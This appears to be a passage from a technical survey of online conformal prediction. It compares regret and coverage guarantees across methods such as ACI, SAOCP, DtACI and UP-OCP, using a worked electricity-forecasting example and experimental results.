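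1. Take the empirical distribution of the t−1 past scores, which gives each of them equal weight.
2. Mix it with the prior, giving the prior a weight of 1/√t. The prior has all the weight in round 1, 10% in round 100 and 1% in round 10,000.
3. For any target coverage that a user requests, play the corresponding quantile of the mixture.
4. Observe the new score and add it to the record.

Users can ask for a new level at any time, and the ranges never cross. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) prove in *A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* that methods that run a separate tracker for each level can also put the thresholds in order and keep their regret bounds.

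With the alternating errors, 49 of the 99 errors before day 100 are 0, and they carry 0.445 of the total weight. Reaching the median takes another 0.055, which must come from the prior's share of 0.1. That puts the half-width about 55% of the way from 0 to 200 MW, at 109 MW. The next day it is 100 MW, a change of 9 MW, whereas follow the leader would change it by 200 MW. Over 10,000 days, with the scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is about 24, compared with 2,500 for follow the leader.

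The general proof rests on an equivalence. The threshold in round t minimises

[total pinball loss on past scores] + (√t + 1) × [expected pinball loss under the prior].

With a uniform prior, the expected loss is a parabola with curvature 1/R. One new score changes the slope of the total by at most 1, so it moves the minimum by at most R/(√t + 1) and adds at most half that distance to the regret. Over T rounds, these additions sum to about R√T, and the prior term adds about 0.5R√T. Regret is therefore at most about 1.5R√T on every data sequence. Gradient descent has a bound of the same order, but its user must fix the target level in advance, whereas the Bayesian bound holds for all levels at once.

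The method also does well if the scores turn out to be i.i.d. and continuous. With probability at least 1−δ over the past data, coverage at that moment differs from the target by at most

√(log(2/δ)/(2(t−1))) + 1/(√t − 1) + 1/(t−1).

In round 10,000, with a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this puts coverage between 87.6% and 92.4%. The prior, which protects against difficult sequences, widens the guaranteed margin from about 1.4 points to 2.4.

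Zhang, Lu and Yang tested a version of the Bayesian method that gives old scores less weight on AMD's share price. They matched its memory to the length of ACI's data window so that extra tuning gave it no advantage. At a 90% target, it covered 89.9% of outcomes, compared with 90.1% for ACI and 89.3% for MVP. For Nvidia's shares, the figures were 89.7%, 89.9% and 89.1%. The method thus stayed close to the target without a proof that it would, but two share prices are limited evidence.

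### Regret over every interval

Low regret over a whole record means little if no single threshold suits the whole record. Suppose the utility's errors are 20 MW for 5,000 days and 200 MW for the next 5,000. The best fixed half-width for a 90% target is 200 MW. If the utility used 200 MW throughout, it would have zero regret, even though its ranges would be ten times too wide for the first 5,000 days.

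Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore use strongly adaptive regret, which is the largest regret over any k consecutive rounds, measured against the best threshold for those rounds. In the example, playing 200 MW throughout has a regret of 18 MW per day on any stretch within the first 5,000 days.

Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) runs many copies of gradient descent, starting a new one every round. Each copy runs for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides the number of its starting round, so a copy that starts in round 64 runs 64 times as long as one that starts in round 65. At any moment, some active copies have only recent data and others have a long record, but the number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. SAOCP combines the active copies' thresholds in a weighted average, giving more weight to copies that have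 had lower losses than the combined threshold.

For scores between 0 and 1, SAOCP's regret is at most 15√(k(log T + 1)) on every interval of length k, for all k at once. This growth rate is close to the best possible, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful to the utility. With T at 10,000, the bound is about 48√k. Always choosing the widest threshold gives a regret of at most 0.1k, which is below SAOCP's bound for every interval in the record. The case for SAOCP therefore depends on its performance in experiments.

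Bhatnagar and colleagues ran it on 5,111 time series from forecasting competitions, scaled between 0 and 1, with 120 test rounds each. The table gives averages over 4,227 daily series, using a 90% target and Prophet, a forecasting model that did poorly on these series. The last two columns are for the worst stretch of 20 rounds.

| Method | Coverage | Median width | Worst coverage gap | Worst regret |
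|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal on all past scores | 59.9% | 0.349 | 61 points | 0.051 |
| Gradient descent with self-scaling steps | 86.2% | 0.354 | 22 points | 0.008 |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | 17 points | 0.005 |

A gap of 61 points means about 14 misses in 20 rounds, where the target allows two. SAOCP's gap means about five misses. Its ranges were no wider than those of split conformal prediction, so the improvement came from changing the width at the right times.

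ARIMA, a classical statistical model, forecast the same series much better. With ARIMA, split conformal prediction had better overall coverage than SAOCP (89.6% against 87.5%), but SAOCP still had narrower ranges and a smaller worst gap. In a separate test on photographs, the images switched between clean and corrupted every 500 rounds. SAOCP and self-scaling gradient descent stayed closest to the target, especially just after a switch.

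### Learning the step size

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) introduces a different method for performing well over short periods. Dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI) runs several copies of ACI over the whole record, each with its own step size. The experiments used eight copies, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128 on the miss-rate scale.

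After each round, DtACI multiplies each copy's weight by a factor that shrinks as the copy's pinball loss grows. It then spreads a small fraction of the total weight equally among the copies and uses the weighted average of their settings. Without this spreading, a copy with a large step that did badly through years of calm could have so little weight that it would barely affect the average when a sudden shift made it useful.

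DtACI's regret bound applies to time intervals of a length the user picks in advance, which was 500 rounds in the experiments. The benchmark may change from round to round, and the bound grows with the total distance the benchmark moves. SAOCP's bound covers all interval lengths at once. In tests by Bhatnagar and colleagues, SAOCP usually had lower regret over 20-round intervals than DtACI, which they call by its earlier name, FACI.

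Gibbs and Candès compared DtACI with MVP and with AgACI, an earlier method that also combines step sizes but weights them by their losses over the entire record. In one simulation, the shifts were small, then large, then small again. DtACI increased its step when the shifts grew and reduced it when they shrank. AgACI was slow to increase its step and never reduced it, and MVP barely adjusted. On i.i.d. data, DtACI did slightly worse than the other two because it can't reduce its step to zero.

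ACI's local coverage had depended heavily on the choice of score, a weakness that DtACI did not show on the stock data. For all four stocks tested, DtACI's coverage over 500-day windows stayed near 90% with both scores, and it fluctuated very nearly as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

This could still have come from wide ranges making up for earlier misses. To check, Gibbs and Candès grouped the days by the miss rate that DtACI fed into the conformal procedure. A method that only reacts to its past mistakes would cover too often when that rate is low and too rarely when it is high. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups, which suggests that DtACI had learned suitable widths.

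### Giving old losses less weight

Running many copies takes computing time, and SAOCP runs more of them as the record gets longer. *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (Zhang, Bombara and Yang, 2024) instead uses discounted regret, in which a loss from s rounds ago counts λˢ times as much as the latest one, for some λ below 1. With λ = 0.999, the effective memory, 1/(1−λ²), is about 500 rounds.

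Discounted regret gives a reason to use ACI's fixed step, even though that step can lead to linear ordinary regret. For scores between 0 and 1, gradient descent with a fixed step of √(1−λ²) has discounted regret of the best possible order. A step of η therefore suits a memory of about 1/η² rounds. The utility's step of 0.05 corresponds to 400 days, and a step of 0.01 to 10,000. At η = 1, the memory is a single day, which fits the wild swings in the earlier example.

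The user still has to choose λ, and Zhang, Bombara and Yang leave open how to learn it from the data. Their own algorithm does remove another requirement, since it needs no upper limit on the scores in advance. They tested it on photographs whose corruption changed over time, with a 90% target:

| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Worst gap over 100 rounds | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
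| Split conformal | 84.3% | 129.5 | 47 points | 1.6 |
| Self-scaling gradient descent | 89.9% | 124.5 | 9 points | 1.1 |
| DtACI | 88.9% | 123.4 | 12 points | 3.0 |
| SAOCP | 88.3% | 119.2 | 10 points | 11.1 |
| Discounted method | 88.4% | 118.5 | 8 points | 1.1 |

The discounted method had the smallest sets and the smallest worst gap, and it ran in about a tenth of SAOCP's time. Its sets were about 5% smaller than those of self-scaling gradient descent, but its overall coverage was 1.5 points lower.

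### What low regret leaves open

Regret compares a method's thresholds with the best fixed threshold for the same forecasting model, so it doesn't measure the quality of the forecasts. If the model is poor, the best fixed threshold is large, and a method can match it with ranges too wide to be useful. Low regret therefore doesn't show that the system as a whole is informative. Most research on online conformal prediction takes the forecasting model as given, according to *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026).

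An auditor can calculate regret from a record of thresholds and scores, but regret doesn't determine how often the ranges failed. If every error is exactly 100 MW and the coverage target is 90%, a range with a constant half-width of 98 MW misses every day and has a regret of 1.8 MW per day. Widening the half-width to a constant 120 MW eliminates the misses but raises the regret to 2 MW per day.

A regret bound also doesn't give the auditor a miss rate to hold the utility to. Gibbs and Candès found that DtACI's long-run miss rate can differ slightly from α when its weighting parameters stay constant, though the difference was negligible in their examples. They proved that the miss rate converges to α if those parameters shrink to zero, but advised against this in most settings because it makes the method adapt more slowly.

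Over 10,000 rounds, the discounted method's 88.4% coverage would mean 160 more misses than the target allows. A regret bound alone does not limit this excess, whereas ACI with a step of 0.01 guarantees that it is at most 101.

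## Does either guarantee imply the other?

Neither guarantee implies the other in general. A method can have low pinball regret and never cover an outcome, or cover exactly the target share of outcomes while its regret grows every day. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about how the data arise, researchers have to prove the two bounds separately for each algorithm.

Ramalingam and colleagues showed that low regret implies coverage if the scores are i.i.d. and well spread out, and if the thresholds depend only on past scores. On other data, low ordinary regret does not guarantee coverage, but low swap regret, a stricter kind, does if the scores are well spread out.

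### When the scores are i.i.d.

Suppose the utility's errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200 MW. With a 90% target, the right half-width is 180 MW. A half-width of 160 MW covers only 80% of days. The slope of the expected pinball loss at any half-width is the coverage there minus 0.9, so it rises steadily from −0.1 at 160 MW to 0 at 180 MW. The average slope over those 20 MW is −0.05, so using 160 MW instead of 180 MW adds 1 MW to the expected loss per day. A half-width of 170 MW covers 85% of days, which halves the coverage gap and cuts the extra loss to a quarter, or 0.25 MW per day.

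If coverage stayed 10 points too low, the utility's regret would therefore grow by about 1 MW per day. A method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of days can't sustain such a shortfall, so its coverage must approach the target.

Ramalingam and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Let R be the regret over T rounds, with scores between 0 and 1. For any positive ε, with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−ε²/(2T)),

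|observed coverage − (1−α)| ≤ C√((R + ε)/T) + ε/T.

The constant C depends on how the scores are distributed and equals √2 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ε terms account for chance differences between the observed losses and misses and their expected values. The square root appears because regret limits the sum of the squared coverage gaps.

The theorem assumes that the scores are smoothly distributed, with at most a certain share in any narrow interval and at least a certain share in any wide one. The upper limit ensures that a threshold close to the right one has nearly the right coverage, and the lower limit ensures that a threshold far from the right one has a noticeably higher loss.

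The resulting bound is loose. Over 10,000 rounds, ACI with a step of 0.01 has a regret of at most 55. For evenly spread scores, this regret alone allows a coverage gap of 10.5 points, and allowing for chance raises the bound to about 29 points at 95% confidence. ACI's own coverage proof limits the gap to 1.01 points on any data. If regret grows like √T, the theorem's bound shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The theorem is useful for showing that coverage converges, but an auditor could not use it to estimate how many misses to expect.

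Low regret on i.i.d. data implies more than the correct number of misses. It keeps the sum of the squared gaps between coverage and its target small, so coverage at each moment must be close to the target in most rounds. Liang and colleagues object that regret measures designed for adversarial data often have no direct link to coverage at each moment, but such a link exists when the data are i.i.d. In their work on portfolio algorithms, Liu and colleagues prove a related result about width. If the density of the scores is at least κ everywhere in their range, the average threshold's expected squared distance from the right quantile is at most 2/κ times the average regret per round.

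Coverage doesn't imply low regret even on i.i.d. data, as the alternating unlimited and empty sets show.

### When the scores pile up on one value

Constant scores are trivially i.i.d., but they violate the smoothness condition. Suppose the forecast is off by exactly 100 MW every day, and on day t the utility uses a half-width of 100 + 10/√t MW, which falls from 110 MW on day 1 to 100.1 MW on day 10,000. With a 90% target, the pinball loss on day t is 1/√t MW, which adds up to about 199 MW over 10,000 days. The best fixed half-width, 100 MW, has no loss. Average regret is therefore about 0.02 MW per day and keeps falling, yet coverage is 100% instead of the 90% target.

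*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* gives this example for the absolute loss, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to pinball loss. Low regret does not imply coverage either. With a half-width of 100 − 10/√t MW on day t, the utility's interval misses every day, yet its regret averages only 0.18 MW per day over the 10,000 days.

These two failures are not equally serious. A range that is barely wide enough every day is better than ACI's range on the same data, which drops below 100 MW on one day in ten to produce the required misses. Missing every day by a fraction of a megawatt is harmless only if the range is used for something that tolerates near misses, and pinball regret doesn't distinguish between a range that just succeeds and one that just fails.

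### When the scores follow a pattern

On adversarial data, a method can do better than every fixed threshold and still never cover an outcome. Ramalingam and colleagues show this with a 50% target and scores that alternate between 0.5 and 1:

| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Threshold played | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pinball loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss of a fixed threshold of 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

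The threshold is 0.1 too low every day, and the loss is 0.5 per unit of shortfall, so the daily loss is 0.05. The best fixed thresholds, those between 0.5 and 1, have an average loss of 0.125. (The losses printed in the paper, 0.1 and 0.25, omit the factor of 0.5.) Over 10,000 days, the regret is −750, but coverage is zero.

The method follows the pattern in the scores, which the benchmark can't do. This gives the method an advantage of 0.125 per day, so it can be too low every day without its regret becoming positive, as long as the added loss is less than that advantage.

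The example doesn't depend on the 50% target. Suppose the utility's errors alternate between 100 and 200 MW, and its target is 90%. The best fixed half-width is 200 MW, with an average loss of 5 MW per day. Half-widths alternating between 95 and 195 MW have a lower average loss, 4.5 MW per day, but the intervals miss every time.

An algorithm can have low regret on every sequence and still produce such thresholds. It could output 0.4 and 0.9 for as long as the scores follow the alternating pattern, and switch permanently to gradient descent as soon as they don't. Its regret is at most a small constant before the switch and grows like √T afterwards. On the alternating scores it never switches, so its threshold never covers the score.

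Low regret over shorter periods doesn't guarantee coverage either. In the example above, the method's regret is 0.05 on a single day and negative on every longer stretch, so its strongly adaptive regret is tiny. Gui and colleagues note more generally that bounds on pinball regret over all intervals don't directly imply coverage.

### When the threshold depends on context

The same failure can occur on i.i.d. data if the method sees information about the coming day, called context, before it picks the threshold. In a second example from Ramalingam and colleagues, each day is independently type A or type B with equal probability. The score is 0.5 on type A days and 1 on type B days. A method that sets the threshold to 0.4 on type A days and 0.9 on type B days has the same losses as before, and again never covers.

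Smoothness alone doesn't fix this. Suppose there are four equally likely types of weather, and the errors are spread evenly over 0–50 MW on the mildest days, 50–100 MW on the next type, then 100–150 MW and 150–200 MW. Taken together, the errors are spread evenly from 0 to 200 MW, so their overall distribution is smooth. With a 50% target, the best fixed half-width is 100 MW, and its expected loss is 25 MW per day. If the utility instead always uses the bottom of the day's range (0, 50, 100 or 150 MW), it falls short by 25 MW on average. Its expected loss is then 12.5 MW per day, half that of the best fixed half-width, but its coverage is zero.

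The i.i.d. proof fails here because it requires the next score to be independent of the threshold. In this example, whenever the utility chooses a threshold of 150 MW, the error is always at least 150 MW.

This problem arises when the weather sets the width of the range, which is often where the weather would be most useful. Using the weather only in the point forecast avoids the problem, as long as the scores stay i.i.d. and the threshold depends only on past scores. The problem also affects methods that guarantee low regret within each of several groups, because the threshold for each case depends on which groups the case belongs to.

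### Gradient equilibrium

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* explains in general terms why one guarantee can hold without the other. Gradient equilibrium means that the average slope of the losses tends to zero, which for pinball loss is equivalent to long-run coverage. When the threshold equals the score, the loss has a kink and no unique slope. Romano and colleagues use the slope for a success in that case, which is consistent with coverage counting the round as a success.

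A slope shows whether a threshold was too high or too low, but not by how much. Suppose the forecast error is always 100 MW and the target coverage is 50%. If the half-width alternates between 50 and 150 MW, the slopes cancel and coverage is exactly 50%. The loss is still 25 MW every day, while a constant half-width of 100 MW would have no loss. Gradient equilibrium therefore allows thresholds to be far off, as long as the slopes balance. Low regret doesn't require this balance, so the thresholds can all be too high or all too low if the total loss is no larger than the benchmark's.

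*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* proves that the same thing happens with squared error, whose slope changes smoothly, so the kink in the pinball loss isn't the only cause. Suppose daily peaks average 800 MW with a standard deviation of 50 MW. Forecasting 800 MW every day gives an average squared error of 2,500. A forecaster who somehow announced each day's actual peak plus 50 MW would also average 2,500, so the regret would be zero even though every forecast was 50 MW too high.

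In a simulation with independent, normally distributed data, gradient descent on the squared error with a constant step size of 0.2 drove the average bias to zero but not the average regret.

Gradient equilibrium is closer to a condition called "no move regret" in the same work, which compares the method's choices with the same sequence shifted by a constant amount. In the alternating example, adding 0.1 to every threshold would remove the whole loss, so a method with no move regret could not keep alternating between 0.4 and 0.9. For convex losses, gradient equilibrium implies no move regret. The converse holds for losses whose slopes change smoothly, but the pinball loss isn't one of them. For example, a half-width of 100 + 10/√t MW against a constant error of 100 MW has no move regret, because its average loss tends to zero, but it covers every day instead of at the target rate.

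### Regret for each threshold value

Swap regret is the loss that the best replacement rule, chosen after the last round, would have saved. Such a rule replaces each threshold value with a fixed value wherever the method used it, for example 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1. Ordinary regret is limited to rules that replace every value with the same number, so swap regret is never smaller. In the alternating example, the 0.4 and 0.9 replacements above remove all the loss, so swap regret grows by 0.05 per day.

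This restores the link to coverage because the method can no longer gain an advantage by varying its thresholds. On the rounds when it used 0.4, both its threshold and the benchmark's were fixed. If no other fixed threshold would have done much better on those rounds, 0.4 must be close to the (1−α)-quantile of their scores, so it must have covered about a 1−α share of them.

The resulting property is coverage for each threshold value, the stricter standard that Bastani and colleagues proposed to rule out alternating sets. Ramalingam and colleagues call it threshold-calibrated coverage and prove that it is equivalent to low swap regret if the scores are smooth within each group of rounds. They restrict thresholds to an evenly spaced grid so that values recur. If the swap regret is R and the method played the value v on n rounds, then

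|coverage on those n rounds − (1−α)| ≤ C√(R/n) + δ.

C depends on the smoothness of the scores, and δ accounts for the grid spacing and for scores that lie close together. Conversely, if coverage is within γ of the target for every threshold value, swap regret is at most a constant times γ²T. Both directions hold without i.i.d. data and for methods that use context.

For evenly spread scores, that constant is at most 1. If coverage is within 3 percentage points of the target for every threshold value, swap regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 9, and so is ordinary regret. Coverage thus implies low regret if it holds separately for each threshold value.

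In the other direction, the guarantee is weak for rarely used values, because all the swap regret could come from one of them. With a swap regret of 9, a value the utility used on only 100 days could have coverage 42 percentage points from the target, even before adding δ.

Probability forecasts have a similar equivalence. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates a 1997 result that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who bases decisions on them alone has any swap regret.

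### What fails without smoothness

When the half-width is 100 + 10/√t MW, each value occurs only once. The best swap rule replaces them all with 100 MW, so swap regret is 199 MW, the same as ordinary regret. This regret is low, but coverage is still 100%. Each half-width has only one score, so the scores for that half-width can't be smooth, and its coverage is either 0 or 100%.

Repeating the values doesn't solve the problem if the scores fall between them. Suppose the utility rounds its half-widths to multiples of 10 MW and its errors are spread evenly between 100 and 110 MW. A half-width of 100 MW or less never covers, and one of 110 MW or more always does. If the utility always uses 110 MW, its coverage is 100%, but its swap regret on the grid is zero because no other grid value would do better at a 90% target. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for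 Convex Losses*, prove for the median that such a distribution exists for every fixed list of thresholds, whatever algorithm chooses among them.

Hu and colleagues avoid the smoothness condition by measuring calibration as swap regret. They add up the loss that a better threshold value would have saved, rather than counting misses for each value. By this measure, the utility that always uses 110 MW is nearly perfectly calibrated, since the best half-width not on the grid of threshold values, 109 MW, would save only 0.05 MW per day. This may satisfy someone who cares about the size of errors, but not a regulator who requires a 10% miss rate.

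### The need for random choices

Low swap regret on every sequence also requires the method to choose its thresholds partly at random. Suppose an opponent can predict the utility's half-width and sets the error to 200 MW whenever the half-width is 100 MW or less, and to zero otherwise. Each half-width is then always followed by the same error, so replacing it with that error would remove all the loss. With a 90% target, the utility's swap regret grows by at least 10 MW per day. ACI can still reach 90% coverage overall on this sequence, even though its half-widths above 100 MW always cover the error and the rest never do.

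If the utility draws its half-width at random, the opponent can know the probabilities but not the draw. Hu and colleagues give a randomized method whose expected swap regret grows no faster than √T log T, within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The previous best rate for such losses was about T^(2/3).

The main difficulty was choosing the grid. A fine grid keeps rounding errors small, but it leaves few rounds for each value, so chance has more effect on which value looks best in hindsight. A coarse grid reduces the effect of chance but makes rounding errors larger. Hu and colleagues use several grids at once, with finer ones when the next score is nearly certain and coarser ones when it could fall almost anywhere.

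A utility that needs only long-run coverage can avoid both the grid and the random draws. A bound on linearised regret is enough to guarantee that coverage, and deterministic gradient descent satisfies such a bound.

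## Can one algorithm give both guarantees and keep its sets small?

ACI already gives both guarantees, but the two proofs are separate and the user must choose a step size. Liu and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a bound on its linearised regret has both guarantees, and they use this result to build a method with no step size. Small sets are harder to guarantee. On some data sequences, every method whose coverage approaches the target must use sets many times longer than the shortest fixed interval that would have reached that target.

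### Linearised regret

Linearised regret replaces each round's pinball loss with the straight line that touches the loss curve at the threshold played. If gₜ is the slope there (α after a success, −(1−α) after a miss), the linearised regret against a fixed threshold u is

g₁(q₁ − u) + … + g_T(q_T − u).

Because the pinball loss is convex, linearised regret is at least as large as ordinary regret, so an upper bound on it limits both.

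The slopes add up to αT minus the number of misses, which is the excess with its sign reversed. Multiplying out the brackets therefore gives

(g₁q₁ + … + g_T q_T) + u × excess.

Raising u by one unit changes the linearised regret by the excess, so a method can keep linearised regret low against every u only if the excess is small. Ordinary regret lacks this property because a benchmark far from the scores has a large true loss, so the method's regret against it can be low even when the excess is large.

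This explains the earlier case of low regret with 100% coverage, in which the error is always 100 MW and the half-width is 100 + 10/√t MW. (In general form, the score is always S and the threshold is S + 1/√t.) Take a half-width of 90 MW as the benchmark. The slope is 0.1 every day, so on the straight line the loss at 90 MW is 1 MW per day lower than at 100 MW. The actual loss at 90 MW is 9 MW per day, because that half-width would miss every day. After 10,000 days, ordinary regret against the benchmark is about −89,800 MW, while linearised regret is about 10,200 MW. Because the utility's linearised regret keeps growing by about 1 MW per day, its 100% coverage doesn't contradict the theorem.

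### From linearised regret to a miss count

Suppose an algorithm's linearised regret against u is at most F(u), for every u. Then u times the excess is at most F(u) minus the sum of the products gₜqₜ. After a miss, −gₜqₜ is (1−α)qₜ, which is less than (1−α)Sₜ because the threshold was below the score. After a success, it is −αqₜ, which is never positive. So

u × excess ≤ F(u) + (1−α)(S₁ + … + S_T).

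Dividing the inequality by a positive u gives an upper bound on the excess, and dividing by a negative u gives a lower bound. The inequality holds for every u, so one can pick the u that gives the tightest bound. Liu and colleagues write the result with the Fenchel conjugate of F, which is the largest value of u × excess − F(u) over all u.

The best u may be far above any possible score. With 10,000 rounds, scores between 0 and 1 and a 90% target, the last term of the inequality is at most 9,000. At u = 10,000, it adds only 0.9 misses to the limit, and the rest of the limit is F(u)/u. An algorithm therefore has a good coverage bound if F(u) grows only slightly faster than u.

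Gradient descent does not fit this pattern because its F(u) contains the term u²/(2η). With a step size of 0.05, the theorem limits the excess to 607 misses, while ACI's own proof limits it to 21. The theorem is more useful for algorithms whose thresholds have no obvious upper limit, because it doesn't require one.

### Two imaginary stocks

The new method, UP-OCP (universal portfolio online conformal prediction), derives its thresholds from the decisions of an imaginary investor. The investor starts with a wealth of 1 and divides it in each round between two stocks. With a 90% target, they work as follows:

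- The miss stock multiplies the money in it by 10 after a miss and loses all of it after a success.
- The success stock multiplies the money in it by 10/9 after a success and loses all of it after a miss.

In general, the winning multiples are 1/α and 1/(1−α). If every round had exactly a 10% chance of a miss, both stocks would break even on average. If the miss rate stayed away from 10%, money invested in some fixed split would grow exponentially. For example, with 200 misses in 1,000 rounds, an investor who always put 20% into the miss stock would end with about 2 × 10¹⁹ times their starting money.

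The investor doesn't know the best split in advance, so UP-OCP uses the universal portfolio, a rule that Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich studied. It averages over all fixed splits and gives more weight to those that have made more money. Its final wealth is smaller than that of the best fixed split by a factor of at most √(π(T+1)), which is 56 after 1,000 rounds. For these two stocks, the average has a simple closed form. If there have been N misses before round t, the share of wealth in the miss stock is

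λₜ = (N + ½)/t,

which is close to the observed miss rate. With W as the wealth before the round, the threshold is

qₜ = W × (λₜ − α)/(α(1−α)).

This threshold is also the investor's stake. A miss adds (1−α)qₜ to the wealth, and a success subtracts αqₜ. But a miss happens only when the threshold is below the score, so each gain is at most (1−α)Sₜ. With scores between 0 and 1, wealth after 1,000 rounds is therefore at most 901. Two hundred misses would have given the investor far more than that, even after dividing by 56, so a 20% miss rate is impossible. By the same reasoning, the miss rate approaches α on every data sequence, as long as the scores don't grow exponentially.

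### The first three rounds

Suppose the utility has a 90% target and its forecast is off by 30 MW each day. On day 1 there are no earlier misses, so λ is 0.5 and the half-width is 1 × (0.5 − 0.1)/0.09 = 4.4 MW. The 30 MW error is larger than this, so the day is a miss and the wealth becomes 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Day | Earlier misses | Share in miss stock | Wealth before | Half-width (MW) | Result | Wealth after |
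|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.4 | Miss | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 36.1 | Success | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 6.2 | Miss | 6.94 |

The half-width changes by multiplication, unlike ACI's. If the error on day 2 had been 40 MW, a second miss would have raised the wealth to 37.5 and the next half-width to 306 MW. These swings shrink as the record grows, because one more miss then changes λ only slightly.

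Although UP-OCP has no step size, its starting wealth of 1 is in the units of the score. A utility that measured errors in gigawatts would start with a half-width of 4.4 GW instead of 4.4 MW. The choice of unit affects the early rounds, but the coverage bound depends on it only logarithmically.

The formula also produces an empty set, and therefore a certain miss in the next round, whenever N + ½ is less than αt, because the threshold is then negative. The number of misses can therefore never be more than half a miss below the target, but it can be well above it. As a result, UP-OCP is likely to cover slightly less often than it should.

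### How fast coverage converges

Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024) had earlier turned bets into thresholds in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*. They used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, which sets the threshold to the wealth times the excess, divided by t. They proved a regret bound within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. They also proved that the miss rate converges to α if the scores are bounded, but they did not give a rate of convergence, which the theorem of Liu and colleagues provides.

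KT betting treats a miss and a success as equally likely, while UP-OCP accounts for how rare misses should be. When the two methods have the same wealth and a sizeable excess, UP-OCP's threshold is about 1/(α(1−α)) times as large, which is 11 times at a 90% target and 21 times at 95%. UP-OCP can therefore react much faster when errors suddenly grow.

For scores between 0 and D, UP-OCP's miss rate differs from α by at most

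ε + √(2α(1−α)ε), where ε = [ln(1 + (1−α)D(T+1)) + ½ ln(π(T+1))]/T.

The two logarithms come from the limit on wealth and the universal portfolio's shortfall. A similar formula holds if the scores grow like a power of t. The table gives the largest possible gap in the miss rate after 10,000 rounds at a 90% target:

| Method | Scores up to 1 | Scores up to 100 | Scores up to t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 0.01 | 1.0 points | No useful bound | No useful bound |
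| KT betting | 5.5 points | 6.3 points | 8.1 points |
| UP-OCP | 1.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |

Gradient descent has the better bound if the utility knows the scale of its errors. UP-OCP's advantage is that a wrong guess about the scale hardly matters. Scores can grow roughly like t² in practice, as the forecast errors for Apple's share price did in the data Liu and colleagues used.

UP-OCP's bound also improves as misses become rarer. At a 99% target with scores up to 1, it is 0.7 points, while KT's stays at 5.5. UP-OCP's regret grows no faster than √(T log T), compared with √T for gradient descent with the ideal step, so avoiding the choice of a step increases the regret bound by a logarithmic factor.

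### A test on American Express shares

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on American Express's daily opening share price from 2008 to 2018. They forecast the price with Prophet and set a coverage target of 95%. For comparison, they also ran self-scaling gradient descent and DtACI, which averages copies of ACI with different step sizes.

| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average set size | Median set size |
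|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| KT betting | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | Infinite | 12.6 |
| Self-scaling gradient descent, tuned | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

KT betting's sets missed the true value 15 days in a row, which fits its slow reaction to larger errors. DtACI's sets were ordinary in size on a typical day but unlimited on at least a tenth of days. UP-OCP had higher coverage than KT betting and smaller sets on average, though its widest sets were slightly larger.

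UP-OCP's coverage was 1.8 points below target, or 68 misses per 1,000 days instead of 50. On three other stocks and on electricity demand, the shortfall was between 1.7 and 1.9 points. A shortfall this consistent looks like an effect of the asymmetry in the threshold formula rather than chance. Liu and colleagues consider a gap of this size negligible in practice, but it means over a third more misses than the target allows. They also suggest correcting it by requesting slightly more coverage than needed, with a margin proportional to 1/√T.

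Lower coverage makes small sets easier to achieve, so the average sizes in the table flatter UP-OCP in comparison with gradient descent. A fairer test is to compare sizes at equal coverage. The researchers ran the methods at 50 targets between 75% and 95%, and UP-OCP still had the smallest average sets across this range. (They left DtACI out because its average was infinite at every target.)

Gradient descent also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its step size after seeing which setting performed best on the whole record, which no real user could do. The best setting was 25 for American Express, 100 for Amazon and 1 for electricity demand, so a user could not copy it from one series to another. UP-OCP came close to the tuned method without this help, which is stronger evidence in its favour than the difference in average size.

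### The shortest fixed interval

Neither a miss count nor pinball regret measures set size directly. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's average interval length with the length of the shortest fixed interval that contains at least a 1−α share of all the outcomes. As with regret, the benchmark is chosen after all the outcomes are known.

The results depend on whether the order of the data is arbitrary. One of Srinivas's examples, adapted here to the utility's half-widths, shows why. Suppose the target coverage is 50%, and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 MW in the first half of the record, then either between 0 and 200 MW or between 0 and 0.02 MW in the second. If the errors grow, a fixed half-width of 2 MW meets the target by covering the whole first half, but if they shrink, 0.02 MW is enough because it covers the whole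 second half.

A method that must reach 50% coverage in both cases has to commit itself before it can tell them apart:

- If it covers at least half of the outcomes in the first half, its half-width there averages at least 1 MW. Over the whole record, that is at least 0.5 MW, or 25 times the best fixed half-width if the errors then shrink.
- If it covers fewer, it must cover more than half of the outcomes in the second half, even if the errors grow. Its half-width then averages more than 100 MW there and more than 50 MW overall, which is again 25 times the best fixed value.

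Moving the scales further apart can make this factor arbitrarily large. ACI and UP-OCP, whose coverage approaches the target on every sequence of bounded scores, necessarily have this problem.

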